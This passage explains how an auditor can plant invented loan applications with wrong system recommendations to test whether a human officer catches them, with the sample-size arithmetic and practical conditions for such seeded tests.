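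Seeded cases avoid much of this uncertainty. The auditor adds invented applications with wrong system recommendations to the officer's normal work and counts how many the officer catches. One might look like record D, with a 40% limit applied to a loan for which policy 3.2 allows 50%. Airports test their staff similarly by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If the officer approves all ten seeded errors, the auditor can practically rule out that she normally catches half of them, because an officer who did would approve all ten only about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). Catching all ten is weaker evidence of a good review, because an officer who misses a quarter of such errors would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. To conclude with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 5%, the auditor would need 59 catches without a miss, the same number as for a clean sample of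 records.

The seeded cases have to look real, or the officer will recognise them. The lender also has to stop any letters they would trigger. The cases should include several kinds of error, because an officer who notices a wrong limit may still overlook a forged payslip. The lender should tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests, without saying when. The results describe only how an officer usually works, so the auditor still needs the log of opened files to find out whether she reviewed a particular applicant's refusal.
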